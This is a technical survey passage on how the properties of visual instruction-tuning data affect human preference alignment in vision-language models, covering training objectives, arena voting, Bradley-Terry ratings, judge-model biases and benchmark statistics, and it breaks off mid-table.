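# Which properties of instruction-tuning data align vision-language models with human preferences

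## Instruction tuning of vision-language models and the meaning of preference alignment

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can write replies to requests about images, such as photographs or charts. Researchers also call it a multimodal large language model (MLLM), a large vision-language model (LVLM) or a large multimodal model (LMM). It learns how to reply from visual instruction tuning, a training stage that uses many thousands of examples, each with an image, an instruction and the answer the developers want.

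An instruction-tuning dataset can contain quick questions about colours and counts, long conversations, or anything in between, and the choice affects the finished model. Of two models from 2023, LLaVA did well in conversations about images, while InstructBLIP did better on older academic benchmarks that call for answers of a word or two. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) remarked in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* that nobody knew the root cause of this difference, because the models differed in both architecture and training data. The same difficulty arises in working out which properties of the data lead people to prefer one model's answers to another's.

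### How the model is built and trained

A vision-language model usually has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A connector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted vectors and the user's instruction as input and generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

LLaVA (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*) is about the simplest version. Its image encoder is CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with text, and its language model is Vicuna, an open model tuned for chat. The connector is a single matrix $W$, which multiplies the image features $Z_v$ to give the language model $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$, a sequence of "visual tokens" with as many dimensions as its word vectors. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines*, replaces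 the matrix with a small two-layer network. Other models use more complex connectors, such as InstructBLIP's Q-Former, which uses learned queries to extract a limited set of image features. In *Vision-Language Instruction Tuning*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2024) tabulated several dozen models and divided nearly all of them into the same three parts.

*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu et al., 2026) describes a shift from "late fusion", its term for LLaVA's way of attaching a finished encoder to a finished language model, towards models that process images and text jointly. But it finds that a dedicated vision encoder remains the dominant choice for image understanding, in models such as Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4.

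LLaVA's training has two stages. In the first, Liu and colleagues took 595,000 image-caption pairs from the web and converted each into a single-turn exchange in which the instruction asks for a brief description and the answer is the original caption. They froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the matrix $W$. This stage lets the language model use image features, but it cannot change how the model tends to write, because the model's weights stay fixed.

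In the second stage, visual instruction tuning, the encoder stays frozen while the connector and the whole language model train on instruction data, so this stage changes how the model answers. LLaVA-1.5 needed only about 6 hours for the first stage and 20 for the second on eight A100 GPUs. A university group can therefore repeat the second stage with different data, and the evidence on data properties depends on such repeats.

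Some developers add a third stage, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as a regular phase of training but notes that most multimodal models of the time skipped it.

### What the training objective rewards

During instruction tuning the model sees the image $I$, the instruction $x$ and a reference answer made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$. The training procedure adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this sum as small as possible:

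$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid I, x, a_{<i})$$

Here $p_\theta(a_i \mid I, x, a_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the reference answer, given the image, the instruction and the answer's earlier tokens. A token assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss includes only the answer's tokens, so the model is not trained to predict the user's words. The marker that ends the answer is one of these tokens, so the model also learns where to stop.

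An example that Liu and colleagues give in the LLaVA-1.5 paper shows the consequence. Asked what colour shirt a man is wearing, a model could correctly answer "Yellow." or "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." If the dataset contains the short answer, training raises the probability that an answer begins with a bare colour word and ends right after it. If it contains the full sentence, only one word depends on the colour, and the remaining tokens teach the model to name the subject, write a full sentence and stop there. The formula measures closeness to the reference answer, token by token, with no separate terms for fact, form or whether a reader would be pleased. Training therefore treats a false detail in a reference description the same way as a true one, and the model learns to write details of that sort.

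The formula also gives one reason the proportions in a dataset matter. Suppose that nine in ten reference answers are one word long and that nothing in the questions hints at the length. A model then minimizes its loss by putting nine tenths of the probability on the short form, and if it always picks the most probable token, it will answer briefly every time. If the instruction states the desired format, the model can distinguish the cases. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues added a sentence asking for "a single word or phrase" to short-answer questions. They contrast this with InstructBLIP, which replied "yes" when a user asked whether a picture was unusual and requested a detailed explanation. They attribute that reply to ambiguous prompts and to InstructBLIP's frozen language model, which left the small Q-Former to control the output's length.

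### Two early sources of data

Academic visual question answering sets are the older source. Researchers built them to test image recognition, using questions with short, checkable answers, and later reused them for training. VQA-v2 and GQA cover general questions about photographs, OKVQA adds questions that need outside knowledge, and OCRVQA covers text in images. The shirt question, with the answer "Yellow.", is a typical sample.

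GPT-4 generated LLaVA-Instruct-158K, the dataset used to train the first LLaVA. The version of GPT-4 that Liu and colleagues used accepted only text, so they gave it human-written captions for each image and the coordinates of boxes around the objects. GPT-4 used these to write 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 samples of what the paper calls complex reasoning. The only human annotation in the process was a handful of seed examples.

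One picture in the set shows people loading luggage into a black car in an underground garage. GPT-4 received the positions of the people, backpacks and suitcases, and five captions, one of them about people trying to fit all their luggage into an SUV. For the conversation part, it wrote the question "What type of vehicle is featured in the image?" and answered in a complete sentence that it is a black sport utility vehicle. For the reasoning part, it asked what challenges these people face. In its answer, it described the scene again, then explained that the group has to fit many bags into one car and inferred from the number of bags how much they are carrying.

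Much of this style comes from the instructions given to GPT-4, a few paragraphs that set the tone, length and subject matter of the whole dataset. *Visual Instruction Tuning towards General-Purpose Multimodal Model* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reprints them. The conversation prompt instructs GPT-4 to write as an assistant that is looking at the picture, to ask about object types, counts, actions and positions, to leave out anything uncertain, and to give detailed answers to complex questions.

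Both sources are imperfect records of what users want. The academic sets are terse, and GPT-4 wrote about images it had never seen. *To See is to Believe* (2023) argues that reformatted question sets and text-derived answers both limit fine-grained understanding of images, and it offers instead a dataset written by GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Mixing the two sources soon became normal. LLaVA-1.5 trained on 665,000 samples that combine academic questions with GPT-4-written ones, and *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) uses 22 million samples, including captions, charts, code, counting and science.

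### What "human preference alignment" covers

In this literature, preference alignment is the degree to which people, or a model judging in their place, prefer one model's answers to another's. The word "alignment" can suggest something broader, and some authors encourage that reading. *OmniAlign-V* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) mentions "human values" in its abstract, but in the body of the paper uses "alignment" to mean following instructions and giving helpful assistance.

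The criteria that researchers apply show what "preference alignment" means better than the term itself does. For the first LLaVA, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. *M2-omni* (2025) introduces a preference stage because answers after instruction tuning were often too brief, lacked fluency, missed the point, had the wrong format or contained hallucinations, meaning statements that the image does not support. Apart from hallucination, most of these are problems with the quality of the writing.

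Neither list includes refusing harmful requests or holding any particular values. A model could rank first on such a benchmark and still help with a dangerous request, because the questions rarely test for this. Some training sets are exceptions. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated answers from 12 vision-language models for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. Yu and colleagues also count safety among the aims of the alignment stage, along with fewer hallucinations, better conversation and stronger reasoning.

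A gain in "preference alignment" can mean different things in different papers. *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs* (2025) compares five approaches to preference training. RLHF-V and RLAIF-V aim at trustworthiness, Topic-Overwrite at hallucinations, and MMPR mainly at step-by-step reasoning. Only VLFeedback explicitly targets helpfulness. The source of the preference judgments also varies. More than 50 people helped create the 120,000 samples in *MM-RLHF*, whereas VLFeedback's ratings come from a model.

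### Learning from pairs of answers

Instruction tuning gives the model one answer to imitate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gives it two answers to the same question, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. With the image included, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid I, x)}\right)\right]$$

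where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood after instruction tuning, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. Each fraction measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, and $\beta$ governs how far the model may drift from the reference. Behind the formula is the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the chance that a person picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between two hidden scores. DPO never estimates those scores separately, since the log-fractions times $\beta$ take their place. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round weigh most in each update, and without that weighting Rafailov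 and colleagues found that the model could degenerate. Whatever distinguishes winners from losers in the pairs, length included, is what the model picks up.

### What counts as a controlled comparison

To show that a property of the data matters, an experimenter needs to train the same base model on two datasets that differ in that property but have the same images, the same number of samples and the same teacher (the stronger model that wrote the answers). Few published comparisons meet this standard. The first LLaVA paper contains an early ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one ingredient and is meant to hold the rest fixed. Liu and colleagues trained on different parts of LLaVA-Instruct-158K and had GPT-4 score the answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4 given the true captions and bounding boxes. The sample counts in this table are derived from the sizes of the three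 parts.

| Training data | Samples (approx.) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| All three types | 158,000 | 85.1 |
| Descriptions and reasoning | 100,000 | 81.9 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 67,000 | 80.5 |
| Conversations only | 58,000 | 73.8 |
| No instruction tuning | 0 | 21.5 |

The base model and the teacher stay the same throughout, which is a strength, but the amount of data rises along with its variety, so the 11-point gap between the first and fourth rows has two possible causes. The third row gives some evidence that variety matters, because about 9,000 extra samples of the missing types bring 6.7 points and the next 91,000 bring only 4.6, which is hard to explain by volume alone. A run with 67,000 samples, all of them only conversations, would have shown which cause was responsible. The test is also small, with 90 questions about 30 images, and its questions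 came from the same GPT-4 pipeline as the training data. GPT-4 also judges the answers, so a model that has picked up its style may have an advantage.

Later work has the same problem on a larger scale. Zhao and colleagues compare a model trained on 778,000 samples with one trained on 946,000 that include their new dataset. The second training set is about a fifth larger, but it also has different images and a different teacher. The difference in size may matter least, since Liu and colleagues could discard up to 75% of LLaVA-1.5's data at random without a significant loss in performance. The change of teacher is a more serious problem. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), which compares preference datasets under equal conditions, finds that training on highly ranked answers has a benefit similar to distillation, where a weaker model improves by copying a stronger one. A dataset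 with longer answers from a better teacher may therefore produce better results because of the teacher.

Holding the base model fixed is easier. Li and colleagues tuned the same three models (LLaVA, BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo) on their own dataset and on two earlier ones, so a quirk of one architecture could not determine the result. But each dataset combines several properties, and the experiment ranks whole datasets rather than individual properties.

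Some properties are hard to separate even in principle. Open-ended questions usually have longer answers, which increase the number of training tokens if the number of samples is fixed. Keeping the number of tokens fixed instead means using fewer images. Experimenters therefore have to accept one of these imbalances and report which one they chose.

The cleanest comparison in these early papers is LLaVA-1.5's test of adding one sentence that specifies the answer format. Adding VQA-v2 to the training data first raised the score on MME, a test of yes/no questions, from 809.6 to 1197.0. Adding the format sentence to the same data raised it further, to 1323.8, but lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test closer to natural conversation, from 27.7 to 26.3. The paper's text attributes the entire MME gain to "merely including" VQA-v2, although about a quarter of it came only after the format sentence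 was added.

The small drop on MM-Vet may be noise. When Liu and colleagues ran the first LLaVA three times on the same 60 open questions, without retraining it, the standard deviation was 2.0 points for the overall score and 6.3 for detailed descriptions. That was a different test, but a gap of a point or two between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference on any test of this size.

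## How preference alignment is measured

The most direct way to measure preference alignment is to ask people to vote. On a voting site, a visitor uploads an image and types a request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer. The resulting rankings can disagree with benchmark scores. On the leaderboard in *WILDVISION* (Lu, Jiang et al., 2024), CogVLM-Chat is rated 125 points above LLaVA-1.5-13B, although LLaVA-1.5 scores higher on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge.

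Collecting human votes takes time, so most experiments on training data instead use a judge model to compare two answers to each question on a fixed list. The value of a reported gain depends on how closely the judge's choices match those of human voters and how much the voters agree with each other.

### Votes in an arena

Lu and colleagues collected 8,076 votes on more than 20 models in 102 days through their site, WildVision-Arena. Users could chat for several rounds before choosing the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both bad", and the site revealed the models' names only after they voted. Users picked no winner in about 29% of votes (979 ties and 1,326 "both bad"). The left answer won 2,932 times and the right one 2,839 times, so voters as a group showed almost no preference for either side of the screen. Most of the users' questions asked a model to recognise, describe or analyse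 something, often in pictures from games, films and television.

A larger collection comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that already ran such contests between text-only models. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) includes 30,000 of the site's image "battles", in which about 14,000 users writing in 90 languages compared 17 models. The answers average 394 tokens, three times the length of those in WildVision's released battles. Homework problems, diagrams and pictures containing text are common. Chou and colleagues think most voters work in science and engineering and live in North America, Europe or East Asia, and note that medical images and help for people with poor sight are underrepresented. In this literature, "human preference" therefore means the preference of people who try chatbots for free on a public website.

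### From votes to ratings

A plain win percentage would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Both groups avoid this with the Bradley-Terry model, the same model of choice that lies behind DPO. Each model $m$ gets a strength $\beta_m$, and the chance that $A$ beats $B$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$$

An ordinary logistic regression estimates the models' strengths. Each battle is one row of data, with $+1$ in the column of the model shown first, $-1$ in the column of the model shown second, and $0$ everywhere else. The fitted coefficients are the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. To estimate the uncertainty, Chou and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the battles.

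WildVision-Arena publishes its ratings on the Elo scale known from chess, on which 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

CogVLM-Chat's 125-point lead over LLaVA-1.5 predicts that it will win about 67% of their head-to-head comparisons. The regression has no category for ties, so Lu and colleagues duplicated every vote and counted half of the ties as wins for each model.

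A single rating per model cannot reproduce the win rate of every pairing. GPT-4o's rating of 1235 against 1132 for GPT-4V implies that it should win 64% of the time, but it won 77% of their actual battles. Counting ties as half-wins may explain part of the difference, since it pulls the two ratings together. The rest could come from GPT-4o doing better against GPT-4V than against other opponents, which a single rating cannot capture.

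### Length and other features of style

Voters react to how an answer looks as well as to what it contains. To separate the two, Chou and colleagues added style to the regression:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z)$$

The vector $z$ holds the differences between the two answers in length, bold type, lists, headers and the number of named entities (such as people, places and products), a proxy for how specific an answer is. The coefficients $\gamma$ show how strongly each feature is associated with winning after controlling for the strength of the two models.

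| Type of request | Length coefficient | Named-entity coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Captioning | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Humour | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Homework | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Entity recognition | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Length has the largest coefficient for every type of request except entity recognition, where voters care more about names. Bold type has a small positive coefficient overall (0.05), while lists and headers have slightly negative ones.

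A length coefficient of 0.46 for captioning means that when two equally strong models caption the same picture and their length difference is one unit, the longer caption wins with probability $\sigma(0.46) = 0.61$, an advantage of about 80 Elo points. For all requests together, the longer response wins with probability $\sigma(0.27) = 0.57$, an advantage of 47 points.

Chou and colleagues do not define their "normalized difference" in length, so it is unclear how much longer "one unit" is. If they divided the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, a caption twice as long as its rival would differ by only a third of a unit and get 54% of the votes. If they measured in standard deviations, a difference of one unit would be common and the 61% would apply to many real battles. The ranking of the request types is the same under either definition, but the size of the effect depends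 on which one they used.

A longer caption may mention more of what is in the picture, so the coefficients also do not show that padding sways voters. Correcting for length discounts that extra detail along with the padding. Chou and colleagues plausibly suggest that captioning tops the table because most models caption acceptably, which leaves voters little to compare except style. Only 11% of captioning battles ended in "both bad", against 31% for homework.

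Correcting for style changes some models' rankings considerably. InternVL2-26B was the best-rated open model in the raw votes but fell in most categories after the correction. On the group's own 500-question test, its answers averaged 515 tokens, compared with 316 for GPT-4o. Chou and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which developers train a model to write long or nicely formatted answers, though they don't consider this necessarily bad. Any dataset that lengthens a model's answers can raise the model's rating in the same way.

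### How often people agree

A judge model can hardly agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Chou and colleagues had three experts, all doctoral students, judge 100 battles that users had already voted on. Excluding ties, users agreed with experts 72% of the time, nearly as often as experts agreed with each other (77%). With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%.

Lu and colleagues ran a similar check on 100 votes and found that users and experts agreed 72.5% of the time. The number looks the same as Chou's 72% but probably stands for closer agreement. Lu and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance from the observed agreement $p_o$:

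$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Their agreement of 72% and kappa of 0.59 imply a chance rate of about 33%, which suggests that ties were among the options. With only two options, the chance rate would be 50% and the kappa only 0.44. Shorter answers to simpler questions might explain why the WildVision votes are more consistent.

Images seem to make it harder for annotators to agree on which answer is better. In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had ten annotators compare 100 pairs of answers for each of eight kinds of task. The annotators agreed 73.2% of the time on text-only requests, but 62.5% of the time when the request also contained an image. In the six other tasks, which involved images, video or audio, agreement ranged from 58.7% to 63.2%. The prompts differed from task to task, so the images may not account for the whole drop.

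Ji and colleagues then added written feedback that critiqued each answer and suggested improvements. Agreement on requests with images rose to 70.5%, while agreement on text barely changed (74.1%). This fits their explanation that annotators who only choose between two answers have to weigh several qualities, such as correctness and style, against each other, and that each annotator does so differently unless the criteria are explicit.

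Rankings are much more stable than single votes because individual disagreements largely cancel out over hundreds of battles. Chou and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model to 516 battles labelled by experts, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.88 with scores from users' votes. The high correlation also suggests that there was no large difference in taste between users as a group and experts, since such a difference would not cancel out.

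### Automatic benchmarks

A new model needs days or weeks on a voting site before its rating stabilizes. Developers who want to compare ten versions of a dataset therefore use a fixed set of questions. A judge model receives the image, the question and two answers, one from the model under test and one from a fixed reference model.

| Benchmark | Questions | Judge | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
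| LLaVA-Bench | 90 in one version, 60 in another | GPT-4 (text only) | GPT-4 with a written description of the image |
| WildVision-Bench | 500 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| VisionArena-Bench | 500 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
| MM-AlignBench | 252 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |

LLaVA-Bench comes from the first LLaVA paper. GPT-4 grades the model's answers and a set of reference answers, and the score is the model's grade as a percentage of the reference grade, so it can exceed 100. Ji and colleagues report 100.59 for a version of LLaVA-1.5-13B after preference training, which means GPT-4 graded its answers slightly higher than the reference answers. This is weak evidence about vision, because neither GPT-4 nor the model that wrote the reference answers is given the image.

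WildVision-Bench and VisionArena-Bench take their questions from users. For WildVision-Bench, Lu and colleagues filtered out unsafe images and near-duplicates and sampled 500 varied conversations. For VisionArena-Bench, Chou and colleagues grouped English single-turn prompts by topic and sampled evenly from the groups. In VisionArena-Bench, the judge first writes its own answer, then corrects mistakes in the two candidates and weighs whether they are helpful, relevant and concise. It then gives one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" to "significantly worse".

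WildVision-Bench and VisionArena-Bench both reproduce the human rankings of their own sites well, but a benchmark built from one site's user questions is a less reliable guide to the votes on another site. The Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two rankings, is 0.94 between WildVision-Bench and the votes on WildVision-Arena. Against the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, with a different set of 16 models, WildVision-Bench's correlation drops to 0.80, while VisionArena-Bench, whose own site is Chatbot Arena, reaches 0.97.

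Zhao and colleagues made MM-AlignBench because they found WildVision-Bench's questions repetitive and simple. They chose detailed pictures and added charts, diagrams and posters. GPT-4o then wrote questions about the images, and two of the authors refined the questions and removed weak ones. MM-AlignBench includes creative requests about images, which Zhao and colleagues say WildVision-Bench lacks.

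MIA-Bench measures only whether a model follows each of the layered instructions in a prompt. Researchers report the result as a single score rather than a win rate, so a model can do well with answers that people would not prefer on other grounds.

### What a win rate and a reward mean

WildVision-Bench and MM-AlignBench convert the judge's verdicts into two numbers. The win rate is the share of questions on which the judge rates the model's answer better or much better than the reference. The reward score averages the verdicts, with "much better" counted as $+100$, "better" as $+50$, a tie as $0$, "worse" as $-50$ and "much worse" as $-100$.

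On MM-AlignBench, GPT-4o's answers were much better than the reference 81 times, better 124 times, equal 12 times, worse 31 times and much worse 4 times. Its scores follow directly:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{81 + 124}{252} = 81.3\%$$

$$\text{reward} = \frac{81 \cdot 100 + 124 \cdot 50 - 31 \cdot 50 - 4 \cdot 100}{252} = +49.0$$

A tie counts the same as a loss in the win rate but adds zero to the reward. LLaVA-NeXT-34B therefore has a win rate below half on WildVision-Bench (49.2%) but a positive reward ($+2.5$). The two metrics can also rank models differently on the same verdicts. On MM-AlignBench, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by Zhao and colleagues ranks first by win rate, ahead of Qwen2-VL-72B (62.3% to 61.5%), but second by reward ($+19.4$ to $+21.6$), mainly because fewer of its wins were rated "much better" (31 against 43).

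A model's score depends on the reference model it is compared against. Chou and colleagues scored the same models on the same 500 questions against two different references. InternVL2-26B scored 23.3 against GPT-4 Turbo and 54.2 against the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet. The ranking of the models stayed almost the same, but scores from benchmarks with different references cannot be compared directly.

### How much of a difference is luck

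With only 252 questions, a different selection of questions would give a different win rate. The standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the win rate and $n$ the number of questions. For a model that wins half the time on MM-AlignBench this comes to 3.1 percentage points, and for GPT-4o at 81.3% to 2.5 points. The spread of GPT-4o's verdicts gives its reward a standard error of about 3.2 points as well. With 500 questions the error of a 50% win rate shrinks to 2.2 points.

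The standard error of the difference between two models' win rates is larger than that of either rate alone. Assuming the rates are independent, it is about 4.3 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and Qwen2-VL-72B, which differ by 0.8 points, or two questions out of 252. By this estimate, a gap on MM-AlignBench must exceed roughly 8 or 9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This threshold is somewhat too strict, since both models answer the same questions and tend to do badly on the same ones. A more sensitive test would require the verdict on every question, which papers seldom publish.

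Published gains differ in how clearly they exceed sampling error. When Zhao and colleagues added their OmniAlign-V data to the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, its win rate on MM-AlignBench rose by 36.5 points, around nine standard errors. On WildVision-Bench the gain was 6.2 points, a little over two standard errors. The difference between the two gains is too large to be due to chance. It probably comes at least partly from the type of question, because GPT-4o wrote the questions in MM-AlignBench and most of those in OmniAlign-V.

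The standard error formula accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. A judge may also return a different verdict when asked again, and retraining the same model on the same data with another random seed gives slightly different weights. Papers usually report one training run, so the true uncertainty is larger than the standard error by an unknown amount.

### What sways a judge besides quality

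Some judges favour the answer shown first, or the one shown last. In VisionArena-Bench, the judge therefore compares each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) shuffles the order, queries the judge five times and takes the majority verdict. Both methods require more calls to the judge and don't correct biases unrelated to position, such as a preference for long answers.

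Model judges may favor long answers more than human voters do. In WildVision, human voters rated Gemini Pro Vision and LLaVA-NeXT-34B almost equally (1061 and 1059 points, each from more than 1,800 battles), but GPT-4o, judging the benchmark, gave them 35.5 and 51.9. Gemini's answers averaged 66 tokens and LLaVA-NeXT's 165. A stronger preference for length would produce this pattern, but the comparison does not prove that length is the cause, because the two models differ in other ways and the benchmark's questions are only a sample of what users asked.

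Long answers can still score poorly. On VisionArena-Bench, Llama-3.2-11B averaged 457 tokens per answer and scored 11.2, while GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline with a score of 50, averaged 258. Some benchmarks also limit the advantage of length. The style terms in the Bradley-Terry regression estimate the effect of length and remove it from the scores. VisionArena-Bench includes an instruction for the judge to value concise answers. For its reasoning questions, VL-RewardBench pairs only answers whose word counts differ by less than 10%. WildVision-Bench and MM-AlignBench, which many of the results on training data use, report win rates and rewards without adjusting for length.

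A model used as a judge may give its own answers high marks because it is biased or because the answers are good. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to separate these explanations. Twelve models each wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 images, and all twelve then graded all the captions, which produced 1.3 million grades. The researchers put the average grades in a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. They rescaled the columns to make strict and lenient judges comparable, then rescaled the rows to remove differences in caption quality. After this, the diagonal shows how much higher each judge grades its own captions than the other judges do.

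All twelve values on the diagonal were positive, including GPT-4o's. Some models also gave high grades to related models, as LLaVA-1.5 did to others in the LLaVA family. Koyama and colleagues suspect that shared components and overlapping instruction-tuning data explain this. If so, the advantage that the first LLaVA may have had with GPT-4 as its judge would extend to any model trained on answers from its judge or a model closely related to it. The rescaled values show the direction of the bias but not how many points it adds on a given benchmark, and one-sentence captions leave little room for style. A weighted panel of several judges reduced the bias without losing agreement with human ratings.

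Human voters ranked an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro first and GPT-4o second, but VisionArena-Bench put GPT-4o first by 1.5 points, with GPT-4o as the judge and GPT-4 Turbo as the reference. The lead is within the margin of error of both scores, so it does not prove that the judge was biased towards its own answers. However, the benchmark cannot determine the order of close competitors when one of them is the judge.

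*Neglect of the image.* Judges of pictures have a weakness that judges of text cannot have. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 models grade answers from 1 to 10, then replaced the picture with a black rectangle and asked again. A sound judge should lower the grade sharply, since nothing in the answer can be checked any more. With $y$ as the first grade and $\hat{y}$ as the second, they measured the drop as a share of the largest drop possible:

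$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1}\right]$$

For an answer that first earned a 9, Gemini 3 Pro's drop of 0.91 means a loss of about seven points, GPT-5.1's drop of 0.19 a loss of about one and a half, and GPT-4.1 mini's drop of 0.05 a loss of less than half a point. Many judges also failed to detect a wrong image. When Lee and colleagues substituted an unrelated one, the drop was 0.30 for GPT-5.1 and 0.18 for o4-mini, though both models responded almost perfectly to an unrelated question.

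A judge of this kind checks whether the answer fits the question and sounds right, but misses invented details. It would give higher scores to a model whose training data made it fluent and expansive, even if the data also made it hallucinate more. Lee and colleagues tested grades for single answers, though, and a judge comparing two answers might check the image more closely to resolve a contradiction between them.

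### How far judges agree with people

In an early test, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4V pairs of conversations from their site and compared its choices with the users' votes. When the only options were left and right, it agreed with the voters about 78% of the time, roughly as often as Chou's experts agreed with each other. When "tie" and "both bad" were also options, agreement fell to 57%. GPT-4V did well when one answer was clearly better but was poor at recognising ties.

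Later tests use harder cases. *VL-RewardBench* contains 1,250 pairs of answers with human-verified labels, and Li and colleagues chose most of the pairs because four small models had all judged them wrongly. GPT-4o chose the right answer in 62.4% of cases, averaged over three types of question, and Qwen2-VL-72B in 43.0%, which is worse than guessing. Selecting pairs that mislead models can push accuracy below chance, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a judge errs on an ordinary benchmark. Judges failed most often on whether an object was present or what it was, and less often on reasoning, which fits the neglect of the image that Lee and colleagues measured.

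*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 expert-labeled pairs of responses in six areas: general correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. In February 2025, the models that judged these pairs best, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 72% of the time.

Judges have improved since then. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, list accuracies on both tests for newer models.

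| Judge | VL-RewardBench, average | VL-RewardBench, general requests | Multimodal RewardBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.4% | 49.1% | 74.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.5% | 68.1% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.4% | 54.6% | 91.1% |
| MSRL (8 billion parameters) | 75.9% | 75.4% | 80.5% |

The last row is Wang and colleagues' own reward model, which was trained specifically to judge answers. They trained it on 400,000 text preferences before training it on image tasks. It beats the much larger Gemini 3 Pro on the deliberately hard pairs, but Gemini 3 Pro is far ahead on the broader test, where it gets more than 90% right in knowledge, safety and visual question answering.

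GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro score lowest on the general requests in VL-RewardBench, which are the closest match to what people type on a voting site, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not. Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.6% on the 183 general pairs, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so it may be no better than guessing on pairs of this difficulty. Some of the apparent model errors could also be labelling errors. The benchmark's two annotators agreed with an average kappa of 0.70, and selecting pairs that models appear to get wrong tends to select mislabelled pairs too, although Li and colleagues checked for this by hand.

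Both tests also leave out much of preference alignment. Li and colleagues removed pairs in which both answers were correct and differed only in style, because such pairs have no clear winner. Only one of the six areas in *Multimodal RewardBench* covers preference itself. A judge can score highly on both tests by spotting errors and still weigh length, tone or layout differently from human readers. *Omni-Reward* (2025) provides a written criterion for each pair and lets the judge declare a tie. The judge can then no longer rely on its general preferences, but the test measures whether it applies a stated standard, while visitors to a voting site choose between answers without stating their standards.

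## What happens when basic perception tasks dominate the data

A vision-language model can do well on recognition tests and still lose almost every preference comparison. Zhao and colleagues trained a LLaVA-style model on LLaVA-Next-778K, an open mixture of instruction data. It scored 73.6% on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of visual understanding, but won only 3.6% of its preference comparisons on MM-AlignBench. When they trained the same architecture on a mixture that included their own open-ended data, the resulting model scored 73.7% on MMBench and won 50.0% of its comparisons on MM-AlignBench.

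### What a typical mixture contains

LLaVA-Next-778K is the instruction data for LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6), the successor to LLaVA-1.5. About 738,000 of its samples include an image, and the other 40,000 or so are text-only conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues criticise the image samples for their simple questions and short factual answers, many of which come from academic datasets such as VQA-v2 and GQA. They do not report how many of the answers are a single word.

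A rough count is possible for the earlier LLaVA-1.5 mixture because Liu and colleagues listed how many of its 665,000 samples came from each source, along with the sentence they added to each source's questions to specify the format. The shares in this table come from their counts.

| Expected answer | Sources | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word or phrase | VQA-v2, GQA, OKVQA, OCRVQA | 244,000 | 37% |
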